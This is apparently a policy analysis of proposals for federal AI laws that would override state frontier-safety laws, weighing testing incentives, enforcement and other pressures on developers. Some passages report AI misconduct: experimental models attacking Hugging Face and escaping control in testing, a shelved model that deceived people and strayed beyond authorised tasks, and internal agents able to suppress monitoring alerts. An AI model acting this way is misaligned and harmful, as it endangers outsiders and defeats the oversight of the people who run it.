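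The Senate draft could turn out even stricter, since it would let the government block a release. In *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, Stan (2026) says the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

### What each design does to voluntary testing

In the earlier example, developers test their models just long enough to keep the public from campaigning for a six-week rule. The weeks represent how demanding a company's safety practices are, since no known proposal sets a testing period. Now suppose Congress passes a law. If the law creates its own testing duty, assume that it requires three weeks and that every developer complies.

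| | State campaign sure to succeed | 42 percent chance | 24 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal action | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | None |
| Moratorium | None | None | None |
| Ceiling of three weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Floor of three weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

Under a moratorium, only Congress could still pass the six-week rule. A Congress that had just blocked the states without making any rules of its own would be unlikely to pass it. If the chance that it does is 24 percent or less, developers that are free to revise their practices stop testing.

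A federal law that requires testing and bars stricter state rules can increase or reduce testing, depending on how likely a strict state law was. A three-week requirement would increase testing if the threat of state law had led companies to test for two weeks, but reduce it if the threat had led them to test for four. In late 2025 a strict state law looked unlikely because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul had insisted on removing the release ban from the RAISE Act, so a federal requirement would probably have added some testing. Since then, Illinois has required audits and Newsom has ordered work on mandatory safety standards, so a federal ceiling at the level of today's laws would give up more than it would have in late 2025.

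A floor never lowers testing in this example. States can still pass the six-week rule, so developers that were testing for four weeks to prevent it have to keep doing so. But a floor weakens the pressure for anything stricter. Once federal law guarantees three weeks of testing, a six-week rule would add only 16.5 to the public's benefit. A campaign that costs 10 is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10/16.5, or about 61 percent. At any lower chance, developers do only what the federal law requires.

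The table shows weeks of testing but not the downsides of testing. If a fourth week delays useful models and finds few dangers, a ceiling of three weeks is the better rule. People can therefore accept the same table and still want different laws, depending on whether they fear overregulation or catastrophe more.

The executive order affects the same incentive less directly. Suppose the threat of lawsuits made some legislators timid and cut a campaign's chance of success from 42 to 30 percent. Developers would then need only about 0.9 weeks of testing to keep the public from campaigning, less than half as much as before. There is little sign that the order had such an effect on frontier safety laws, since Illinois passed the strictest of the three months after Trump signed the order.

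### What a three-year limit changes

The June draft's override would have ended after three years, so the threat of state rules would have come back as the end approached. How soon a company responds depends on its patience. Take the developer from the earlier example, which has to spend $90 million to keep a safety promise and would face $120 million in costs from the law that follows if it breaks it. Suppose states are certain to pass that law as soon as Congress lets them. If the developer discounts each year of delay by 10 percent, it keeps its promise when

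0.9^t × $120 million ≥ $90 million

where t is the number of years until the override ends. At three years the left side is about $87 million, so the developer breaks its promise. But the left side reaches $90 million after only about three months, and from then on the developer has a reason to behave. A developer that discounts each year by 30 percent doesn't reach that point until about ten months before the override ends. A time limit therefore does little harm to restraint among patient companies and a good deal among companies racing for the lead.

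DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the sections on transparency and audits would have lapsed after three years, along with the preemption. Unless Congress acted, developers' federal duties would have ended on the day the states regained their powers. SB 53 could presumably have applied again, because preemption blocks a state law without repealing it.

The sponsors saw the deadline as a strength. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the deadline would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law changed. But Congress can extend a temporary ban without reconsidering it much. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Developers that expected the same for AI would treat a three-year override as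 lasting.

### How far courts might stretch "specifically regulating the development"

The June draft's override covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. Bullock notes that no existing federal override contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent for it.

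Other statutes give a rough sense of how broad preemption can be. An override of state laws "relating to" a subject is very broad, because it reaches any law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. The federal law on spam email is much narrower. It displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, so a court looks at what the state law names. Bullock places the June draft between the two and expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording.

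He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about pig slaughter. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of certain meat on animal welfare grounds. The Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. It reasoned that otherwise any state could avoid preemption by framing its rule as one about meat sales.

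Suppose a state barred companies from offering a model to its residents until outsiders had tested it for eight weeks. The draft left post-deployment activities, such as offering a model, to the states. But a developer could comply only by arranging the tests before release, so a court that followed the meat case would probably block the law.

Trahan's office and its critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would have overridden. Besides the three frontier laws, the office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The office said that product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, privacy, copyright and child sexual abuse material would survive. MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill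 to Preempt State AI Laws*, warned that the draft endangered civil rights enforcement and laws protecting artists and children. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, because that ban singles out AI development. He thinks it might also have displaced laws like Idaho's on chatbots and children, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train a model.

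The draft offered no binding substitute for some of these laws. It would have replaced the watermarking rule with voluntary federal standards, and smaller developers would no longer have had to summarise their training data.

Unclear wording also weakens the threat of a rule before any court has interpreted it. In the testing example, how long developers have to test depends on the chance that a campaign ends in a rule a state can enforce. Suppose a campaign has an 84 percent chance of passing a bill. If courts are sure to uphold the law, developers have to test for about 3.7 weeks to head it off. If courts are as likely to strike it down as to uphold it, the chance of an enforceable rule falls to 42 percent, and two weeks are enough. Axios reports that Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, was among lawmakers who warned Trahan that the framework could gut the state's data privacy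 laws. Her office had said the draft would preserve general privacy laws. A legislator with that worry may well drop a bill that a court would have upheld.

The FRONTIER Act dropped the phrase. The sponsors' summary describes a ban on new state obligations concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Under that wording, a state might still be able to require a licence or a minimum period of testing, since neither concerns transparency, audits or incident reporting. A developer's lawyers would answer that the bill gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend dangerous models, and that a state licence would interfere with that power. A court could agree and rule that the bill overrides the state requirement, even though its text doesn't say so.

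Companies have more reason to care about this question than about the rest of the clause. In the earlier estimate of what preemption is worth to a developer, almost nine-tenths of the value came from avoiding a state licensing rule. A law that blocked only state paperwork requirements would leave most of the threat in place. Anthropic's draft would have removed the remaining threat by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

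### State laws as a first draft for Congress

When Congress drafted frontier safety rules, it copied much of the text from the states. Bullock finds that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, which was then about eight months old. According to FPF, the two share a computing threshold, a yearly review of the safety framework, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that puts people in imminent danger.

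IAPP's *A view from DC* says the federal draft's appearance so soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 was probably no coincidence, and that the draft would have greatly expanded the bill's audit requirement. Virginia had also considered a licensing system for outside evaluators, much like the one in the federal draft, before its legislature settled for a study.

If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had none of these laws to work from. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and suggests that even their failed bills could serve as a blueprint for a federal law. Congress had other models, including the EU's code of practice and the developers' own frameworks, so it might have written something similar anyway. The states added text that had already made it through a legislature, a governor's review and industry lobbying.

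Congress has learned more from the text of state laws than from their results. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when the June draft appeared, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. A federal ceiling on state rules passed before then would cut off the state audits before anyone knew whether they worked.

Federal drafters have also improved on the state laws they copied. FPF shows that the June draft dropped those laws' requirement of actual harm. That requirement is one reason the state laws may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The same draft left out deception by a model, which the state laws cover, but the July bill restored it. This borrowing and correction works best while both levels of government are still writing rules.

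### The case for federal control

Federal agencies can write detailed rules and revise them as they learn, which Bullock considers their most important advantage. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law gives no agency explicit power to define those standards for AI. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, restrained only by the distant prospect of a lawsuit. He thinks the law is well drafted, but that the state cannot run a complicated technical programme for software companies based elsewhere.

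Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed auditors, revoked licences, written rules on conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for audits. The draft's minimum standards for safety frameworks would also have addressed the minimal compliance that SB 53 permits. According to the office's answers, CAISI's proposed budget was $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, and CAISI could have paid technical experts more than the normal government scale.

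Bullock also argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, and that it cannot build up the expertise in a few months. He points to 12 June 2026, when the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was justified, officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

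Obernolte and Trahan make a simpler argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They say protection should not depend on a person's "zip code", because developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. Ohio has no frontier safety law, so its residents rely on whatever protection California's law provides.

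All of this supports a federal duty, which either a floor or a ceiling would provide. To justify a ceiling, supporters have to show either that stricter state rules would do harm or that Congress will not pass the duty without overriding them. The second claim is plausible, because the June draft offered a federal duty in exchange for overriding state rules, and a floor would still need Republican votes in the new Senate.

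### What could go wrong if only Congress can act

A federal duty protects people only if somebody enforces it. In the example, a moderate state threat produces two weeks of testing. A federal ceiling that requires three weeks does better only if developers do more than two-thirds of the required testing. If they do less, the country ends up with less testing than before, and the states cannot step in.

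Enforcement may be weak. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. He also found that, under the June draft, CAISI could have punished a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes that the July bill depends heavily on a new under secretary, whose office it creates in a single line of its definitions. That office would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and on licensing evaluators. An understaffed regulator also needs insiders to report problems, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

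The sponsors answer that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted 60 days could cost a developer $60 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted it as one violation. FPF cautions that the state laws might turn out harsher in some cases, because they do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. State enforcement is a good safeguard if the federal government ignores violations, but it would not help if the Commerce Department wrote weak rules, since the states could enforce only those.

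Federal law may also fall behind the technology. Suppose more capable models make every week of testing worth twice as much to the public. If a state campaign were sure to succeed, developers would have to test for about 4.9 weeks to prevent it, up from four. A federal ceiling of three weeks would not change, so it would cut testing by nearly two weeks instead of one.

Rulemaking could narrow that gap. The July bill would let the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks without going back to Congress, though the sponsors' summary calls this authority "narrow". Any new kind of duty would still need a new statute. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, once the risks are harder to deny. Because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, he thinks the June draft might have indefinitely locked in a framework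 designed for 2026.

Both outcomes have happened before. Congress sharply tightened car emission standards in 1970, only five years after its first law on the subject. But it narrowed the OCC's power to override state lending laws only after six years and a housing crash. Developers deciding how much restraint they can risk dropping would have to guess which case AI will resemble.

### Bullock and Hammond on the FRONTIER Act

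Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still judged it "net-negative as written", because it blocked so many state laws without replacing them. He said he would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports if they replaced only state rules on those subjects. He had set out this principle in *AI Federalism* the previous November. After the sponsors narrowed the override in July, he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he added that it still had flaws. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office included his comment in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill, so it is probably not his full assessment.

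Someone who fears catastrophe could reply that a one-to-one exchange gives up too much. It takes from the states the duties that have grown with each new state law, and Bullock's worry about locking in a 2026 framework also applies to those duties. His best defence is the possible gap in the July wording. If states could still pass licensing or testing rules, they would keep their most serious threat, and developers would have a reason to do more than the federal minimum.

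Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports a single federal standard. He thinks the bill "gets the AI regulatory balance right" because it regulates only the few companies at the frontier. He also thinks outside evaluators make the law adaptable in a way static rules could never be. If he is right, a ceiling does less harm than the example suggests, because evaluators could ask for more as models improve.

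That depends on evaluators who are willing to displease a client. A very large developer would still hire its own evaluator, much as a developer in Illinois will hire its own auditor, though federal licensing should make rubber-stamping riskier. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, wants a "competitive market" of evaluators who are held accountable for real-world outcomes. Bullock fears competition in Illinois because he expects developers to shop for leniency. Both could be right about different markets, because competition improves evaluations if careless evaluators lose their licence or reputation, but makes them worse if the only penalty evaluators face is losing clients they displease. The July bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether evaluators are independent of the industry, so lawmakers would at least have a chance to notice if they weren't.

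The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That condition would prevent a gap between developers' state and federal duties. It would also change what developers lobby for, since a company that wanted to escape the Illinois audit would first have to help the Commerce Department get its own audits running.

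## Pressures that would remain without state AI laws

If Congress overrode SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, AI developers would still face pressure from lawsuits, European regulators, federal agencies, customers, investors and their own employees. Whether those pressures would keep developers careful depends on what conduct each one covers and how large and quick its penalties are.

| Pressure | Conduct it reaches | Size of the penalty | Speed |
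|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Misleading claims, and conduct that endangers the public | $2,500 per violation in California, but settlements can reach billions | Months to sue, years to finish |
| Negligence suits | Carelessness that injures someone | Damages, up to what the company can pay | Years |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Severe risks from models offered in Europe | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or loss of the European market | Powers date from August 2026 |
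| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practices | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Years |
| Export controls | Foreign nationals' access to a model | The model's revenue | Days |
| Customers and investors | Failures they can see | Lost sales, a lower share price | Days to months |
| Staff | Whatever insiders know and object to | Resignations and bad publicity | Days |

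Most of these penalties can exceed the $1 million that SB 53 allows per violation. The frontier laws' penalties are easier to replace than the requirements that apply before anyone gets hurt: a published safety framework, incident reports and, in Illinois, an audit.

### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

Every state has a generally applicable law against deceiving consumers, and most federal AI bills would leave such laws in force. An attorney general can subpoena a company's documents, sue for penalties and ask a court to order changes.

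The states' campaign against Meta over children's safety gives an idea of the scale. In August 2026, Meta settled the claims of nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to protect children better on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The settlement came almost three years after the main litigation began in 2023 with 42 attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That article says the states' legal strategy won only $942 million from Meta, possibly because it counts different cases.

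Suppose a developer sees a 5 percent chance of a similar settlement in three years and discounts each year of delay by 10 percent. Avoiding that risk is worth 0.05 × 0.9³ × $18 billion, or about $656 million, if the settlement would be $18 billion, and about $34 million if it would be $942 million. Either amount should worry a company more than a fine under SB 53.

On 14 October 2026, eight states, all but one with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of harming children. Florida had sued in June, and its claims included negligence and product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). These suits mostly concern conversations with a chatbot, which the frontier safety laws don't cover. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI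 over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. No state AI law imposes such a restriction, and a judge may doubt that a consumer protection statute allows one.

Attorneys general do not think their existing powers are enough. In November 2025, 36 of them asked Congress to let states use existing laws and pass new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They have an interest in keeping their states' powers, but they also know better than most what they can prove under existing laws.

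### What chatbot companies changed, and why

The best evidence of how companies respond to officials comes from chatbots. But families were suing the same companies and California was passing a chatbot law at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the companies' response was due to the officials.

That law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

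Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month. By then several families had sued it over suicides and other harm to children. Texas had investigated it, 44 attorneys general had sent it and other AI companies a warning letter, and the FTC had demanded information. Newsom had signed SB 243 two weeks before the announcement. The day before it, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators. SB 243 cannot explain the whole change, because it lets minors keep using such chatbots. The company may have wanted to limit its liability, to head off the stricter federal bill, or both.

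The order of events suggests that a private lawsuit prompted OpenAI's parental controls. The parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company on 26 August 2025. OpenAI announced the controls a week later and released them at the end of September. The attorneys general of California and Delaware sent OpenAI a letter about the death only after the announcement. Bonta, California's attorney general, later said he was "encouraged" by steps the company had taken after the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Officials probably still mattered, since the 44 attorneys general had written to OpenAI the day before the parents sued. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) adds that OpenAI sent some of its top people to meet Bonta's office.

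SB 243 had less influence. OpenAI introduced break reminders in early August 2025, before the legislature had passed the bill, though the company could see it coming. OpenAI released a later set of protections, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. By then the law was in force and the company faced a suit from Florida and dozens of private suits, so nobody can say which of these prompted the release.

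Officials' own influence is clearest in OpenAI's restructuring, which California and Delaware could have blocked using their special powers over nonprofits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in May 2025 it dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business after talks with the two states' attorneys general. In a September letter quoted in Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, they told OpenAI that its existing safeguards "did not work". In October they accepted a revised plan on several conditions: the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, its safety committee can halt a model's release, and the directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety questions. Elon Musk was also suing over the restructuring, but the two states negotiated these terms.

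No state AI law gives anyone outside a company's management the power to halt a release. But the two states had this leverage over OpenAI only because it began as a charity, and they have no such leverage over Google or Meta. The safety committee also did not prevent models in testing from attacking Hugging Face.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In its complaint of 16 November 2026, California uses the unfair competition law against OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards. It uses the public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, against OpenAI's testing of experimental models. The California Attorney General says OpenAI removed safeguards from these models, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and left outsiders to bear the risk.

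California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe about $200,000 if the court counted each of the more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's testing as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting its misleading marketing messages individually.

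A court order could matter more than the money. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits it earned from them. Such an order would constrain a developer's testing more than SB 53 does, but it could take a long time to get. Local governments in California sued paint makers in 2000, calling lead paint a public nuisance, and settled for $305 million in 2019.

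OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It says that since the attack it has published a technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It took these steps before California sued but mostly while the state was investigating, so the threat of a suit may have helped prompt them. The suit is three weeks old and has not yet produced any publicly visible change.

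A federal exemption for generally applicable law might not preserve all of these pressures. If a judge ordered OpenAI to test its models in a particular way, the company could argue that the order was in effect a state rule on AI development, which Congress had forbidden.

### Negligence suits and insurance

To win a negligence suit, a person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. Such suits can therefore cover carelessness that no legislator foresaw, but not near misses in which a dangerous model happens to hurt nobody. One plaintiff says she reported a dangerous ChatGPT user to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her suit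 alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

Some groups are suing before a catastrophe happens. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development of their models (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). Their case, set out in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), uses the same California statute as Bonta's. But since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use that law only if they show that they lost money or property, which will be difficult for groups that mainly fear a future disaster.

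Even if victims were certain to win in court, a company would have too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a safety measure costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm each year, but it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by at most $250 million.

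- expected saving to society: 0.0005 × $5 trillion = $2.5 billion
- expected saving to the developer: 0.0005 × $500 billion = $250 million

The measure would benefit society by more than it costs, but the developer, which economists would call judgment-proof, would save only an eighth of that cost.

Insurance could narrow this gap. An insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would charge careless developers more, inspect their work and refuse to cover some of them. But an insured company has less of its own money at stake and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that harm people who aren't customers, since customers already punish companies whose products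 fail them.

Trout doesn't expect developers to buy enough cover on their own. He proposes compulsory insurance, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, though the company did not pay for the research.

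Anthropic's experience supports his doubts about the present market. The company warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurance would need its own law before it could discipline developers, so it can't replace the state laws.

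### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. A developer can follow the code of practice to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

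Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the highest fine for one violation of SB 53. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

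Of all the remaining pressures, the EU's rules come closest to replacing the state laws, because they require safety work before anyone gets hurt. Americans would still lose some protection. The EU's AI Office mostly keeps the frameworks and incident reports it receives confidential. The Commission can withdraw a model only from Europe, and a developer that dislikes the rules can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. It is unclear how fully the AI Act covers experimental models that a company uses only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The Trump administration has repeatedly pressed Europe to relax its digital rules, and the Commission has had its new powers for only four months.

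### What federal agencies can already do

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without an AI statute. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios then reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for violating it. Like the states' consumer protection laws, this power works best against a company that has made a clear and false promise.

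The Commerce Department acted much faster in June, when its export control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after release. By the earlier estimate, each month off the market costs a leading model's developer about $417 million in revenue. No state has imposed anything like that on an AI developer.

A penalty of that size makes companies more careful only if they know how to avoid it. As Bullock notes, people still disagree about how serious the vulnerability behind the order was, and a developer trying to avoid another order has no published testing standard to meet. Export controls also restrict who may use a model, so they offer little protection against careless testing inside a company.

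The White House has also ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. The tests don't cover biological weapons or most ways of losing control of a model. Officials have considered requiring approval before release. Bullock expects security agencies to keep handling dangerous models case by case unless new legislation passes, with wide discretion and little legal basis. Federal officials may well stop a model they consider dangerous, but a developer can't plan its safety work around that possibility.

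### When the market pays for safety

AI developers' customers will pay for safety that protects them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how much of this safety a market supplies. In its scenario, one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer their customers' questions. The AI model saves the firms money, but they pay for its accidents, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

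The developer moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm may add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. Training reduces accidents, but each further step helps less. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The size of b reflects how much a poorly trained model adds to costs, and β how quickly training brings them down. The developer's training lowers costs for every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

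Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals. The developer may spend too little because it pays for all of its training but the firms keep part of the benefit through bargaining.

A simplified example leaves out the firms' own training and keeps their output fixed. Suppose accidents cost the firms a total of $1,000 million/√n, where n is the number of units of training the developer does, and each unit costs the developer $10 million. The combined cost of accidents and training is lowest at about 13.6 units. If the developer can recover only half of what the firms save, it stops at about 8.5 units, and accident costs rise from $271 million to $342 million.

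In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard corrects some of this by raising investment. A strict standard also cuts profits, which may slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and that the firms using the AI model bear the harm from accidents. The last assumption fails for an attack on an outsider. If the victims neither buy the AI model nor sue, the developer gains nothing by protecting them, and in the example it would do no safety training. Markets can therefore be expected to produce chatbots that rarely make embarrassing errors for a travel agency, but they give developers much less reason to prevent a cyberattack on strangers.

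### Investors, a shelved model and resignations

Investors might look further ahead than customers. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, federal securities law required it to describe the risks. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the risk section, which filled 93 of 335 pages, Anthropic warned that models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warned that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

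Investors therefore have reasons to want both more testing and less. The warnings help protect Anthropic if shareholders later claim that it hid the dangers, but they don't reduce the dangers. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested, so they have the same reason as the company to care too little about a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

The best evidence that developers would restrain themselves without state laws is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, planned for October, because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. No law required the delay, and it may have cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers would have noticed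 both faults, so the decision fits Tsoy's account of what markets reward. But OpenAI also made it two months after the Hugging Face attack, while Bonta and the FTC were investigating and Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, so we cannot tell from this decision what the company would have done without those threats.

Employees know the most about a developer's safety work and are expensive to replace. In 2024, after former staff objected in public, OpenAI stopped enforcing agreements that barred departing employees from criticising it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning of human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". Their resignations drew a great deal of public attention to AI risk, but so far neither company is known to have changed a safety practice because of them.

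Staff can also push companies away from caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did. Employees who own shares gain from fast growth. If the most worried employees resign, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged them to in October, those who stay will probably press less for caution.

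### Where courts, insurers and reporters get their facts

All these pressures depend on outsiders learning what a developer did, and outsiders often learn it from one another. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's prospectus, and Bonta's complaint quotes current and former employees. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses public warnings by OpenAI's safety researchers to argue that the company knew its product was dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week.

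Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own research, disclosed in October, which showed that the company's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Companies that see this may decide to publish less in the future. Compulsory disclosure removes that choice and holds careful and secretive developers to the same requirements.

Subpoenas are a poor substitute for state AI laws if Bonta is right that, when he subpoenaed OpenAI, the company mostly gave him material that was already public. An attorney general also has to know that something happened before asking about it.

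Suppose a court would award $500 million for carelessness that a developer could prevent for $100 million. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding out, the expected award is $50 million and the developer does nothing. If compulsory reports raise that chance to 40 percent, the expected award is $200 million and prevention costs less. A disclosure law with tiny fines can thus change a company's conduct by making other penalties more likely, and overriding it would weaken laws that Congress had meant to leave alone.

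So far the state laws have supplied few of these facts, and no incident report under SB 53 is known to have contributed to a lawsuit. Insurers need regular accident data to set prices, but neither California's yearly summaries nor the Illinois audits have begun. A federal law could provide the same information, but a moratorium would not.
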